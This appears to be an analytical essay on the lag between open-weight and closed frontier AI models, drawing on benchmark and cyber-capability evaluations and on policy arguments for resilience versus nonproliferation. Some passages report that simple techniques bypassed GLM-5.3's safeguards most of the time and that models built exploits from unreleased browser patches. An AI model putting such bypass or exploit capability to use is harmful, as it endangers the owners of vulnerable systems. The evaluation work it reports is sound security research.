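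The lags at release show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a line through the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's headline index, and the line reached zero on that date. Dborin didn't believe the forecast, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. Raschka published his count of 93 days on the forecast date.

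### Why the lag is longer in cybersecurity

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry of Epoch AI found in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On its general index, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months since January. Since both results come from Epoch AI, the difference from Raschka's figure probably isn't just due to method. Open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability.

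One likely reason is that a cyberattack requires many steps in a row. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests specific skills with short tasks, separately from whole attacks on a simulated company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break into that network. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Through most of 2025 it had measured lags of six to ten months, so the gap in hacking has narrowed too.

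The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by training on text that contains the answers. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, compared with the average of four on Epoch's index. Raschka's number is probably a few months too low as an estimate of how soon the public will have a model that works as well on unfamiliar problems.

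### The lead that outsiders can't see

All of these lags start from a closed model's release date, but labs use their models before then. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, Amazon's Ergo matched a score that Fable 5 had reached on its release in June. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview to selected partners 63 days before Fable 5's release. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, Ergo was 238 days behind those partners and further behind Anthropic's own staff.

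Safeguards can reduce the lead for ordinary customers. When British and American officials compare hacking abilities, they switch off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Only insiders and approved users have anything like that version. A customer who is refused help with an authorised attack may get more from a downloaded model that is months behind but complies with the request. The measured lead in cybersecurity therefore mostly benefits people with special access and anyone who steals it from them.

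### Kimi K3 and the end of a head start

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The Commerce Department had lifted its export order on Anthropic's models 16 days earlier, but only approved organisations could use Mythos 5. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company published the weights on 27 July and the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure.

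Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3 usually matched or trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the main benchmarks, but was brittle in a way that suggested tuning to the tests. Clark is a cofounder of Anthropic, so he had a competitor's interest in finding faults. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) also warned on the first day that benchmarks might overstate how reliably the model would do real work.

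The hacking tests showed a much wider gap. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The leading models turned an average of 20 into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 turned none. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, although it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. According to The Decoder, this pattern supports the allegation that Moonshot distilled American models.

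*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), published three weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, argued that it was already too late to restrict such hacking abilities. The July tests suggest it was not yet too late, because approved organisations still had a hacking ability that no downloadable model offered.

By September, after a little over five months, Anthropic's partners had lost most of their head start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells a closed alternative, but CAISI also published an assessment of the model's hacking abilities that month. In June, Anthropic had expected many other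 developers to have such models within six to twelve months, and the first open one appeared about three months later.

The lag has stayed about that long since. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

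### Why a bigger budget buys less and less

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that money can't keep a developer far ahead for ever. They compare a leader whose spending on training grows 3.57-fold each year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. The comparison rests on a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier models that relates computation *C* to loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text:

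loss = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵

No amount of computation brings the loss below 1.7. Using ten times as much computation removes about 30 per cent of the remaining loss above that level, so each further improvement of the same size takes more computation than the last.

Both developers also benefit from progress that they share. Better chips give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each unit of computation worth 2.8 times as much. Together these multiply everyone's effective computation by *s* = 3.92 a year. With *g* = 3.57 for the growth of the leader's budget and *C*₀ for the computation both started with, the gap in loss after *t* years is

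gap = 1070 × (*C*₀*s*ᵗ)⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ − 1070 × (*C*₀*s*ᵗ*g*ᵗ)⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵

The gap widens at first because the leader's extra spending brings large improvements. It peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, as the leader has less and less loss left to remove and the other developer catches up.

| Years since the start | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | Further years until the $1,000 developer matches the leader's model |
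|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 4.7 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 9.3 |

The last column follows from the paper's growth rates, though the paper doesn't calculate it. It shows that the performance gap can shrink while the time lag grows. After ten years the leader's model is only slightly better at predicting text, but the poor developer needs more than nine more years to match it. A shrinking performance gap is therefore no reason to expect Raschka's 93 days to fall towards zero.

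Moonshot and Z.ai aren't meek developers either, since their budgets also grow. At the same growth rates, a developer that always spent a third as much as the leader would stay about five months behind. That is close to the measured lags, though nobody outside these companies knows their actual spending ratio.

Gundlach and colleagues tested their idea on real models with mixed results. The best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were quickly catching up with the best models overall. When they instead compared models by size, a rough guide to training cost, the gap looked constant or even growing.

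### If AI does the research

The equation assumes that everyone gets the better algorithms, which is doubtful if Anthropic's "compute multipliers" are as hard to copy as the company says. If AI research becomes automated and the leader keeps the results, outsiders could lose much of the shared progress. In the extreme case, they would benefit only from better chips, and the gap after ten years would be about 0.49 instead of 0.09, even if the leader advanced no faster.

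Automation could also remove the floor of 1.7, which reflects how unpredictable human writing is. A model that learns from its own experiments isn't limited to imitating people. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for AI trained on data it generates itself. They also warn that a tiny difference in loss can decide a contest, just as a small difference in speed can decide a race.

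The same lag in months would also mean a larger gap in capability if progress sped up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones on the length of task they can complete. Closed models double that length every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If they doubled it every month, the same 4.4 months would mean tasks 21 times as long. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, also found that open models were improving faster than closed ones, doubling their task length every 3.9 months.

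Open models can automate research too. According to Clark, Kimi K3 wrote a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for AI chips. The compiler performed as well as established ones on the tasks Moonshot tested. Kimi K3 also designed a chip for a tiny model in a single 48-hour run. Moonshot didn't say it had used the compiler or the chip to train Kimi K3. Open models will give outsiders some of the same help that the labs' own researchers have, but a few months later and with fewer machines to run them on.

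### Resilience or nonproliferation

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that such policies are hard to enforce because the knowledge is widespread and training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. They also think that relying on a few guarded models makes society fragile, since one failure could undo the whole defence. They favour resilience, meaning defences that work no matter who has the model, such as better software security and better screening of email for fraud.

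Ben Brooks, who used to run public policy at the open-model company Stability AI, objects to holding open models back as a precaution. Delaying their release definitely deprives people of some benefits. AISI, though worried about misuse, accepts that people can run an open model without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to their own work and rely on it not to change or disappear. It uses open weights in some of its own safety research.

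The best argument against open release is that it can't be undone, whereas a developer that waits too long can still publish. Delay also gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities, as it did for the Glasswing partners before GLM-5.3 was released.

There is a strong case for waiting to release a model that is well ahead of anything public, but releasing one that is behind adds little risk. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. A law that stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo would barely hinder an attacker, who could use Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, and it would not stop the release of the next Chinese model.

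The value of a few months' head start depends on how fast defenders move. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, saying openness helps defenders. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster than hospitals can. Five months is valuable to a browser maker that can repair a flaw within weeks, but a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years will still be exposed when the head start ends and will have only resilience to rely on.

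Repairs can help attackers find the flaws they fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 studied fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had made public but not yet sent to users. It used them to work out how to attack six versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. An organisation that uses a restricted model to find thousands of flaws therefore also has to deliver the repairs quickly.

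Resilience and delay work best together, because a delay only postpones the harm unless defenders use it to prepare, and they will struggle to prepare if every new ability reaches attackers on the first day. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case for long-term policy, because the measured lags give no reason to think that any country can hold back an ability for years. Their opponents are more persuasive about the first few months after a large jump in ability.

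Developers can also publish a model after weakening its most dangerous abilities. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured how well that model could write working attacks and reduced this ability before releasing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, so much of the ability remained. Someone with enough skill and computing power may also be able to restore the rest with further training.

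### Who gains power from open weights

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that even the most open AI doesn't by itself spread power. A few large companies still control the computing capacity, the data, the paid labour and many of the software tools that developers need. Those companies can also profit when outsiders improve an open model without pay.

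Most people still can't build the next model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined fully described its training data, so people who download these models can change them but can't reproduce them.

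Chinese companies make the best open models despite China's small share of the hardware. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that scarce chips make open release more attractive to a company like Moonshot, which can't serve every customer itself but gains influence when other companies run its model on their own machines.

Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes when stored at half a byte per parameter. It would need at least 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips to fit in memory, so most users will rent it from a cloud company. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card could catch up with frontier performance within about a year.

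Renting an open model still gives customers more freedom than renting a closed one. Several companies can offer the same weights, so they have to compete on price, and low prices help attackers as well as other users. AISI estimated that one long attack on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

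The supply of new open models depends on a handful of developers. If the Chinese companies stopped publishing and Amazon continued, the general lag would grow from about three months to about six. People would keep the copies they had, but those would soon be out of date.

Open weights thus spread the power to use a model far more than the power to make one. This matters most for the fear that a controller could silence its critics. A newspaper that loses access to Claude can move to a company that hosts Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the best model. To stop it, a government would have to put pressure on every host, including those abroad.
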